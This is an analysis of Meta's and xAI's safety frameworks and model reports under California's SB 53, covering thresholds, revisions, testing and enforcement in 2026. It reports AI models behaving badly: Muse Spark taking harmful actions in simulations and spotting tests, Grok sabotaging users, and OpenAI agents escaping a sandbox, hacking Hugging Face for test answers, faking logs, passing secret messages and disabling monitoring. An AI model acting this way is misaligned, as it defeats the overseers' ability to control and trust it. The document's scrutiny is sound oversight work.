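Meta starts with outcomes it wants to prevent and, for each one, writes threat scenarios, or chains of events that could lead to it. In one scenario, a small group with little or moderate skill gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need to help, tests for them, and asks whether the model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Meta first assesses the model, normally without its safeguards, and then assesses the risk that remains once they are in place.

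| Level | 2025 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (version 2: "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant help with a scenario. Release it. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy it. |
| High | The model gives significant help but does not make a scenario possible. "Do not release", and reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only after validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
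| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. "Stop development" until it finds adequate safeguards. | Continued development could itself substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario without adequate mitigation. Develop further only if the risk is within "acceptable levels". |

Version 2 is stricter about what counts as dangerous. The 2025 version included an outcome only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and resources. A skeptical executive could have argued that Meta's model added nothing because a rival's chatbot already offered the same help. Version 2 rules out that argument by making the comparison with a world without general-purpose AI. It also broadens the cyberattack scenarios. The 2025 text described a fully automated attack on a corporate network with state-of-the-art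 defenses, while the new one covers networks with typical defenses if the attack causes mass casualties or significant financial loss.

The prescribed responses, however, are softer. Meta disclosed in its log that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference at the high level may be small, because under the 2025 table Meta also had to reduce the risk to moderate, presumably so that it could then release the model. But another passage in that framework ruled out releasing a high-risk model externally. Meta removed this ambiguity the day before it released a model whose risk it rated as high without safeguards.

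Meta still commits to halting development at the critical level, but less firmly than before. One passage says Meta will continue development only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The table of thresholds requires only that the risk be within "acceptable levels", which it does not define. If Meta ever reached the critical level, it would probably prefer the table's wording.

Much also depends on the two officials, who assign the risk level, decide whether more tests are necessary and approve the release. In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" made the final decision, so responsibility is now easier to trace. But the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the group that builds the models, so he has an interest in releasing them. He seems less skeptical of catastrophic risk than Zuckerberg. In November 2026 he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control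 over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). A successor with Zuckerberg's views could apply the same thresholds much more leniently.

### Promises, examples and aims

SB 53 makes frameworks binding, so it matters whether Meta has promised an action or only described an intention. Its most enforceable promise concerns hacking. Meta gives a model ten tries at each of a set of simple exercises. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and will not deploy it in that setting until it has completed harder tests. The attorney general could prove a breach by comparing the date of those tests with the launch date.

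Meta has also promised to update the framework at least every twelve months, so the next update is due by April 2027, and to give reasons for each change. It says it will publish a model spec and test its models against that spec, but it has set no date. In the Muse Spark report, Meta was still measuring behavior against what it called an internal specification.

Other commitments give Meta more discretion. Meta will publish preparedness reports "in a timely manner" and consult outside experts "where appropriate". It says it has no fixed set of tests that every model must take, because methods change. That is a fair reason, but it means Meta could usually drop a particular test without violating the framework.

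Some of the most precise numbers are only "illustrative" examples that Meta says it may revise. On BioTIER, a test with requests that could support the development of biological weapons, a system should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when users try standard tricks to get around its safeguards. For loss of control, Meta first checks whether a model has abilities such as consistently finishing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. A model with such an ability should be honest at least 40% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and take harmful actions at most 50% of the time on Agentic Misalignment, a test that puts models in simulated situations where they act on their own.

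These limits are lenient, and Muse Spark met the last one only narrowly.

### The Muse Spark report

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and dated its full safety report April 28. An earlier version was probably available sooner, since Williams wrote on April 20 that Meta had published a 158-page safety report the week before, but even that version came out several days after the model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), posted on the day of the release, described the report as part of what the company was presenting that day. If SB 53 covered Muse Spark, a transparency report was due by April 8. Meta could argue that its announcements contained the necessary summary, since the law does not require a 158-page report.

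The main finding was that Muse Spark reached the high level for chemical and biological risk before safeguards were applied. Meta reported that the model did substantially better than human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It also scored 92% on tests of the practical steps in carrying out an attack. One of the three openly available models used for comparison matched that score and did slightly better on tests of biological threats. Under the 2025 framework, Meta might have cited that model as proof that Muse Spark added little. Under version 2, Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution and required safeguards.

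With those safeguards, the finished product refused or safely answered 98% of the BioTIER requests, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison may favor Meta, because it tested its own deployed system but tested its rivals' models through programming interfaces, without any extra protections those companies build into their apps.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
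|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking exercises solved on the first try | 65.4% | Not given | 93.0% |
| Success of attempts to obtain help with cyberattacks | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% |
| Success of persistent attempts to obtain content that breaks Meta's rules | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% |
| MASK, honest answers under pressure | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 47.7% | 0% | 0% |

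Meta rated the cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower, mainly because Muse Spark was worse at hacking than rival models. It rated loss of control the same because it judged that the model could neither do sustained AI research nor pursue a hidden goal without doing worse at its main work. In the test in the table's last row, Muse Spark took harmful actions in almost half of the simulated cases, while two leading competitors took none. Meta called this behavior "within acceptable thresholds" because its limit was 50%, which is hard to reconcile with a careful threshold. Meta published the limit with its framework just as it released the model, so it may have chosen the number after seeing the score.

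Still, Meta published the result, along with the rivals' zeros and several other unflattering figures. If it had wanted only to look safe, it could have left the test out, since neither SB 53 nor the framework required it by name. Meta noted that these simulations gave the model more freedom to act than the Meta AI assistant allowed at the time.

### Outside testers and what Meta withheld

Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognized when someone was testing it. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would with real users. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found effects on behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which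 concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

That is somewhat reassuring, though Meta was checking its own model. The company acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone cannot rule this out.

Other outsiders also took part. A human red team found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, found that Muse Spark was easier to manipulate than the other models it had tested when instructions were hidden in the material the model read. Meta also used PropensityBench, which puts a model under simulated pressure. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) credits the benchmark to a collaboration led by the University of Maryland, but Meta's own scientists ran the test,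 so it was not an independent check.

Meta withheld the full list of its chemical and biological safeguards because publishing it would make the safeguards easier to defeat. It also omitted the detailed steps of its threat scenarios and the numerical results of its tests for ordinary harmful content. The first two omissions fit SB 53's exception for public safety, while ordinary harmful content mostly falls outside the law.

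Meta also wrote that Muse Spark might pose similar risks in the development of novel biological weapons, but that it would assess these fully only when a future deployment called for it. It considered other scenarios more relevant because people could use the model only through Meta's own products. It did not test what someone could do by maliciously retraining the model, because it had not released the weights.

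### Reports on later models

On June 3, Meta published its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. Meta found the same risk levels as for Muse Spark. The next report was on time, as *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) are both dated July 9. Muse Spark 1.1 again reached the high risk level before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in every area.

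Meta also continued to use outside testers. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* reports that in August, during a cybersecurity evaluation Meta ran with the testing company Irregular, one of Meta's models reached the internet by accident and exploited a flaw in a real third-party service.

In October Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models so far. This time it published a model card first and promised the full safety report "soon". In the card, Meta said it could not rule out a high risk level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and that with them the risk was moderate or lower in all three areas (Help Net Security, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, 2026). A model card can serve as the transparency report under SB 53, so publishing the full report later is not necessarily a breach. But customers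 were already using the models while that report was still unpublished.

According to SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, Muse Wonder took harmful actions in none of the Agentic Misalignment tests, compared with 47.7% for Muse Spark six months earlier. Having to publish the earlier figure next to its rivals' scores of zero may have encouraged Meta to fix the problem. Meta also had a commercial reason to fix it, because it was selling Muse Wonder as an agent that works in people's messages, calendars and documents. If Muse Wonder recognizes when it is being tested as readily as Muse Spark did, the score may overstate the improvement.

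Meta's October announcement, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), also uses a new name, stating that the company trains, evaluates and releases its most capable models under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". This may be a third version of the framework or only a new title for the second. The announcement describes no changes. A new title alone would presumably not trigger SB 53's 30-day rule for material changes. The law does not define a material modification, as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so Meta would have to judge whether any other changes qualify.

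## What xAI has published since SB 53 took effect

xAI started further behind than Meta. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without any safety report, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). In 2026 it published reports on at least three new models, one of them on the day of release. It also revised its framework two days before SB 53 took effect, with a statement that the framework complied with the law. Six months later it replaced that version with one that contains more procedure and fewer promises that an outsider could check.

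### From a draft to a claim of compliance

xAI published a draft framework on February 10, 2025, and made one material change to it ten days later. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, still listed the document as a draft in March. A new version followed in August.

xAI (2025) wrote that the December 30 version of its framework "complies with" SB 53, and it copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. At the end of the document, xAI added the training data summary that AB 2013 requires, one day after suing California over that law.

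The December revision was small, and most of it made the framework stricter. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and counted nine material changes in this revision. Five added commitments, three strengthened existing ones and one weakened an existing one.

The December text was fairly specific about biological and chemical weapons. xAI listed the steps at which Grok should withhold detailed help, such as planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining a listed pathogen and carrying out certain laboratory methods. It developed the list with outside experts, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND. xAI used filters to detect these topics in conversations and return a short refusal. It also named six tests that it used or might use, four for dangerous knowledge and skills and two for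 dishonesty and flattery.

### What the two numerical limits allowed

xAI set two numerical limits in December as its "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI had written with SecureBio. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, the test of whether models lie under pressure that Meta also uses.

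MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it appears to believe. A tester might tell the model to protect a company's reputation and then ask whether the company's product has a known defect. In a separate conversation, the tester asks about the defect in neutral terms. If the model consistently acknowledges the defect there but denied it under pressure, the denial counts as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so an evasive answer does not count as a lie.

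Under a limit of one half, a model could lie on 49 of 100 questions and still qualify for release. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, so xAI could meet the limit without improving on a model from the previous summer. Meta's illustrative limit, which requires honest answers at least 40% of the time, is similarly lenient. Neither company has explained why a model that lies in almost half of these cases would be safe to release.

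The limit on restricted questions was stricter, but a persistent user might still get an answer. If a model answered 1 in 20 and each refusal were independent, someone who asked 20 such questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Refusals are probably not independent, because a filter that catches one question about a pathogen is likely to catch the next. Outsiders could not repeat the test because xAI kept the questions private. But California's attorney general could have compared xAI's own result with the limit, which made this one of the most enforceable promises in the framework.

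xAI had also left itself an exception. It wrote that the benefits of some releases might conceivably outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified, and gave the example of a model that helps defenders against hackers more than it helps attackers.

### What changed in June 2026

The next version, the latest known, took effect on June 30, 2026. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, and in this version it adopted much of the Code's vocabulary and procedure (xAI, 2026). It did not mention SB 53.

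| Subject | December 30, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law or code cited | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| Risk areas | Malicious use and loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Safety tests | Six named | None named |
| Numerical limits | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; MASK dishonesty below 1 in 2 | None |
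| When extra safeguards against weapons apply | When a request poses a foreseeable and non-trivial risk | When a request shows intent |
| Condition for release | The two limits, with room to weigh benefits against risks | Risk must be "acceptable" |
| Full risk assessment | No schedule | At least once a year |
| Security | Prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor | Written goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, reviewed yearly |
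| Outside review | Named partners, and possible access for outside testers | No passage |
| Internal use | Review risks such as evading oversight before extensive use | No passage |
| Staff concerns | Anonymous reports of breaches, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" listed as one source of warnings |

Some of these changes are improvements. An assessment is now due every year, and the new security section names the standards that xAI uses. xAI also became more open about hacking. In December it relied on its basic refusal policy because outside tests had put its models below a human professional. By June it acknowledged that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it described extra filters and monitoring of how people use its models.

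The promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable is harder to assess. The June text is stricter on paper, because the promise covers development and use as well as release, and xAI dropped the passage about benefits outweighing risks. However, xAI decides what is acceptable, and the text gives no values for the "risk tiers" and safety margins it mentions. A dishonesty rate of 55% would have ruled out a release under the December version unless xAI invoked its exception, but under the June version xAI could record a judgment that the overall risk was acceptable and release the model.

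The change in when extra safeguards apply could also matter, because someone who wants a pathogen has good reason to hide their intent. A rule that depends on visible intent may miss a request that a rule based on foreseeable risk would catch. The June text partly makes up for this by widening xAI's basic refusal rule to cover clear intent to engage in "dual-use activity", meaning work with both peaceful and harmful applications.

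Harmful manipulation is the least developed addition. xAI defines it as the misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that could cause large-scale harm, and lists it among its four main risk areas. xAI devotes separate passages to how it addresses the other three, but none to manipulation.

In both versions xAI calls the exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify." That is defensible as a statement about method, since nobody can list in advance every way that people might lose control of a system, but it is odd from a company whose founder warns that AI might kill everyone. In June xAI also described more ways of looking for warning signs, including tests of agents in closed environments. But it removed the December version's acknowledgments that models might develop values at odds with people's interests and might behave differently when they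 recognize a test.

### The June text against SB 53's list

xAI does not have to mention SB 53 in its framework, and one document can serve both California and Europe. It does have to describe its approach to each of the ten subjects on California's list.

| Subject in SB 53 | What xAI wrote in June | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Refers to thresholds and risk tiers without defining any | Weak |
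| Safeguards | Refusal training, standing instructions to the model, and filters | Covered |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Decides whether the risk is acceptable before release | Covered for release |
| Outside evaluators | Mentions expert red-teaming but not whether the experts are outsiders | Missing or nearly so |
| Security of model weights | Encryption, access controls and monitoring | Covered |
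| Incident response | Investigation, possible shutdown, and reports to authorities by the legal deadline | Covered |
| Internal governance | Staff responsible for each risk, and compliance reviews | Covered briefly |
| Standards | Two named standards for managing AI risk, considered in annual reviews | Covered |
| Revising the framework | Will review it "periodically" | Weak |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Nothing specific, including on a model that gets around oversight | Missing |

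Omitting outside evaluators and internal use is a greater legal risk for xAI than the passages that give little detail. A company can probably comply by stating that it uses no outside evaluators, but a company that omits the subject has described nothing. xAI could argue that its passage on expert red-teaming covers outside evaluators, and that its promise about the "use" of a model covers internal use. Those readings are strained, and xAI had addressed both subjects directly six months earlier.

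The omission of outside evaluators is especially strange because xAI's reports on individual models show that it uses them, so it could have filled the gap with one accurate sentence. This suggests that xAI wrote the June text with the European code in mind and did not check it carefully against California's list, though it has not explained the omission.

### A revision without an explanation

To find out what xAI changed, a reader has to compare the two documents. Zhu compared twelve pairs of framework versions from seven developers. He split each framework into separate commitments and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, consequences or degree of disclosure. He then checked whether the developer had reported each material change in its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

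The comparison produced 710 entries. On a strict reading, developers failed to identify 64% of the material changes in revisions they had at least partly described. On a lenient reading, which gives credit for naming the general class of commitment that changed, they missed 30%. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place. Developers were also more likely to announce a strengthened commitment than a weakened one.

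xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu left them out of the 64%. They contained 88 material changes. Counting all of these as unannounced would raise the strict figure to about 71%. Meta did better, although its changelog for version 2 fully identified only 27 of 81 changes.

| xAI revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
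| February 10 to February 20, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| February to August 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| August to December 2025 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

In June, xAI weakened, removed or moved half of the 48 commitments that Zhu had traced from the December text. Language models did much of the coding for the study, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. The models sometimes disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, but this does not affect the finding that xAI announced nothing. The exact count of weakened commitments depends on how Zhu divided the text.

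Only the June revision fell under SB 53's duty to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, because xAI made the other three in 2025, before the law took effect. The June revision removed both of xAI's numerical limits, which is hard to call immaterial. xAI therefore had until about July 30, 2026, to publish its reasons, but Zhu found none. In the framework itself, xAI wrote only that it may change its approach as it gains experience. Unless xAI published an explanation that Zhu missed, it appears to have breached the law.

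SB 53 requires a company to explain why it changed its framework, but not to list the changes. xAI could easily have met this duty by writing that it was bringing its framework into line with the EU Code, which may well have been the main reason. But that sentence would not have told readers that the two limits were gone. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each change and its direction. He found no drop in unannounced changes after SB 53 took effect, but he had too few revisions to draw a conclusion about the law's effect.

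### When the Grok reports appeared

xAI came closer to publishing its transparency report by the day of release, as SB 53 requires, with each of the three models below.

| Model | First available | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | February 17, 2026, as a beta | April 7 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, revised July 20 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, revised August 17 |

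The date of the Grok 4.20 beta comes from a news site's article, *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*. xAI wrote in the April report that the model was already available to the public in its apps. Whether the report was seven weeks late depends partly on what the beta was for. Under the definition CounselStack reproduces, a company does not "deploy" a model by giving it to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. xAI could more easily argue that this describes a small trial than a product open to ordinary users.

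Grok 4.5 is a clearer case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the launch on July 8, and PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that the model would leave beta and reach the public on July 9. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) noted that it came without a model card. The eventual card is dated July 14, so it was at least five days late if the model exceeded the law's computing-power threshold, as Grok-3 did in 2025.

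xAI, which had by then renamed itself SpaceXAI, dated its Grok 4.6 card August 12. That was the day it released the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

The position is less clear for other releases. *Grok 5* reports that xAI offered a beta of Grok 4.3 in April to subscribers paying $300 a month. It is uncertain whether xAI published a transparency report with it. On November 10 Musk announced that Grok 4.8 would begin reaching users of the assistant Grok Bot that week, although the model was still going through reinforcement learning (Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026)). When a model is launched gradually before it is finished, it is hard to say when a report is due. If xAI can treat the early stages as evaluation, many people could be using a model before xAI has to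 publish a report on it.

### What the reports contain

The Grok 4.20 report follows SB 53's list most closely. It gives a website, an email address, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and restrictions. The two later cards omit the languages and the email address, though xAI may provide them elsewhere on its website.

xAI also reported in April that Grok 4.20 had lied on 27% of the MASK questions, well below the limit then in force. It published no result for the other limit, the 1 in 20 restricted questions, and wrote only that its filter refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge. The missing number belonged in the summary of results that SB 53 requires, and it would have shown whether xAI had met its own condition for release.

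xAI also reported less favorable results, including that Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the explicitly malicious tasks in a test of agents. It was also more willing than Grok 4 to assist with misuse when an operator's instructions encouraged it, which xAI attributed to better instruction-following. In simulations designed to provoke sabotage, it acted against the user in 14% of cases and against xAI in 4%, both lower than Grok 4's rates. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version to check for deception and scheming, but did not name them or report what they found.

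The later cards are longer but contain less about loss of control. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 states that its main purpose is to show where the model is most useful. Neither that card nor SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reports the sabotage simulations or how often the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. xAI also stopped reporting its manipulation test just after adding manipulation to its framework.

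xAI expanded its account of how well Grok can help build AI. An early version of Grok 4.6 worked for five hours on making its own software run faster. It tested 297 ideas and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI adopted for its live chat service. xAI presents this as an achievement, whereas Meta treats the ability to do sustained AI research as a possible warning sign of loss of control.

xAI changed how it scores honesty as well. Grok 4.5 had a dishonesty rate of only 0.67%, but on a revised version of MASK that does not count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, since an actor reading a script is not lying. It also means that nobody can compare the 0.67% with the 27% for Grok 4.20, because some of the drop may come from the new scoring. xAI now called the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result." In December,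 the MASK limit had been a condition for release.

In the first Grok 4.5 card, xAI stated that it had run one set of questions on biological and chemical weapons with its safeguards on. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026), as revised on July 20, states that the company ran the biology and chemistry tests without safeguards unless otherwise noted, yet the scores are identical. At least one description must be wrong, and the difference matters because safeguards can hide what a model can do. The revision had no changelog and appears to contain a copying error, with the scores from one unrelated benchmark printed under another. When xAI revised the Grok 4.6 card in August, it included a changelog that listed four tests with corrected results but not the original figures.

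xAI wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, and it cited the June framework as the document that defines them. That document contains no such thresholds. xAI may have them in an internal document, in which case the claim could be true, but no reader can check it. If it has none, the statement could violate SB 53's ban on misleading claims about compliance with a framework.

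The safeguards seem to have improved. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. Both models would have met a limit of 1 in 20 on these questions, though the December limit may have covered different ones. xAI therefore probably did not drop the limit because a model was about to fail it. Dropping it still reduced the number of promises the state could hold the company liable for breaking.

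SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes a harder test, in which LatchBio, an independent evaluator, hid biological hazards inside 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research. Grok 4.6 refused in 59.2% of its attempts at these tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model tested to exceed 50% on both, but it failed to refuse in about two in five attempts at the disguised hazards. xAI promised more outside evaluations and wrote that it considers refusing legitimate biological work as serious a risk as helping someone with malicious aims.

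## Incident reports and enforcement in the first year

California acted against xAI two weeks after SB 53 took effect, but under other laws. In December 2025 xAI had updated Grok to let people edit photographs on X, and users began asking it to undress women and children. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) cites an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok made between Christmas and New Year's. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children.

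### The Grok images

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation on January 14, 2026. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating sexualized deepfakes or helping others create them, and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing about them. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok," according to Anews' *California orders Musks xAI to stop sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

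xAI had begun to change Grok before Bonta acted. It had already limited image editing to paying subscribers, as The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after ‘avalanche’ of complaints* reported. It also said that Grok would refuse requests for sexualized images of real people and would block them where they were illegal. On the day of Bonta's letter, however, Reuters could still get Grok to make such images in private, according to Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026).

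In February, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He told Reuters that xAI still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content, and that stopping "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did." He has announced no outcome since.

Virginia and Oregon went further and sued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, on November 23. They allege that such images continue to spread on X, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026). The company called child abuse material "abhorrent" and said it would help the authorities pursue the people who make it.

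SB 53 almost certainly did not require xAI to report any of this to the state.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Whether the Grok images qualified |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and death or injury results | No. People used the ordinary product. |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No. The images involved no weapon of mass destruction, autonomous serious crime or escape from control, and nothing near 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. |
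| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | No. Grok did what users asked, and the reported harm was to people's reputations and mental health. |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | No. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content. |

Bonta relied instead on criminal laws against child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, a civil law on deepfake pornography, and California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. AB 621, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, had strengthened the deepfake law. AB 621 lets public prosecutors sue a company that recklessly helps distribute such images, and they do not have to prove that the person shown suffered actual harm.

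These laws forbid an outcome, so they apply whether or not a company's leaders think the outcome matters. xAI restricted Grok within weeks. By contrast, when xAI removed both numerical limits from its safety framework under SB 53 in June, there was no known response from the state. Bonta achieved somewhat less than this contrast suggests, because xAI made its first change during a global outcry from users and governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California launches investigation into child porn on Elon Musk's AI site* (2026). If Virginia and Oregon are right, the changes also failed to fix much of the problem.

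Bonta's task was also easier than enforcing SB 53 would be, because anyone on X could see the images. People outside xAI cannot see whether it tested for biological risk before a launch, so a state enforcing rules about catastrophic risk first needs a way to find out what companies do.

### What the Office of Emergency Services has said

Incident reports were supposed to give the state some of that information. The first prominent test of this reporting came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look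 for the answers to their test.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable" (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local, 2026).

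Nobody died or was physically injured, so only the deception category could have applied. The testing nonprofit METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because the exception is for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

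The office may still have been right, since the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. But whether it does is a matter of judgment, and a developer normally makes that judgment alone before deciding whether to report. A developer whose leaders think catastrophe very unlikely will tend to conclude that it has nothing to report.

A later case seems closer to a reportable incident. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This apparently happened during ordinary work, so the exception for tests would not apply. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported this to the state.

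Meta's incident involved its model Muse Spark 1.1 and occurred during an August test with the company Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* relays a report that the model entered an unnamed company's systems and altered them. Meta attributed the incident to a configuration error by Irregular and promised a "full retrospective." Irregular noticed the breach and told Meta, but denied that the model had escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated.

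SB 53 did not cover that incident either, according to Mission Local. The public learned of it through the press and Meta's statements. Weeks earlier, KQED had warned that Meta, xAI and other developers could have had such failures without disclosing them. xAI is not known to have disclosed one.

The Office of Emergency Services is not known to have said how many reports it has received. Its first summary is due from January 2027. The summary will be anonymized, so it will not show whether Meta or xAI filed any reports unless the total is zero. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

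### Complaints and lawsuits

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made the most specific public allegations under SB 53, all against OpenAI. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that calls for rating each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group says OpenAI published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune.

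OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It says the Governance Framework explains how its practices match regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI's answer is weakest on that last point. Its best defense may be that promising to rate a model did not commit it to publishing the rating. But SB 53 separately requires a transparency report to summarize the results of assessments made under the framework. The dispute will probably stay unresolved unless Bonta takes it up, because the Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty.

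The allegations were possible because OpenAI had described a rating that outsiders could look for. xAI's June framework refers to risk tiers without defining them, so a watchdog would struggle to show that a rating was missing. But xAI appears to have broken a simpler rule by revising that framework without publishing its reasons. There is no known public complaint to the state about this.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack, but again used other laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models carelessly.

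Bonta's choice of the Unfair Competition Law makes practical sense. The penalty in this case is only $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, but the state is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and to take any profits from it. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

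The complaint also disclosed that OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may have been harmless, and the figure is not a count of cyberattacks. But SB 53 was meant to give the state this kind of evidence, and Bonta obtained it during an investigation in which he also served a subpoena.

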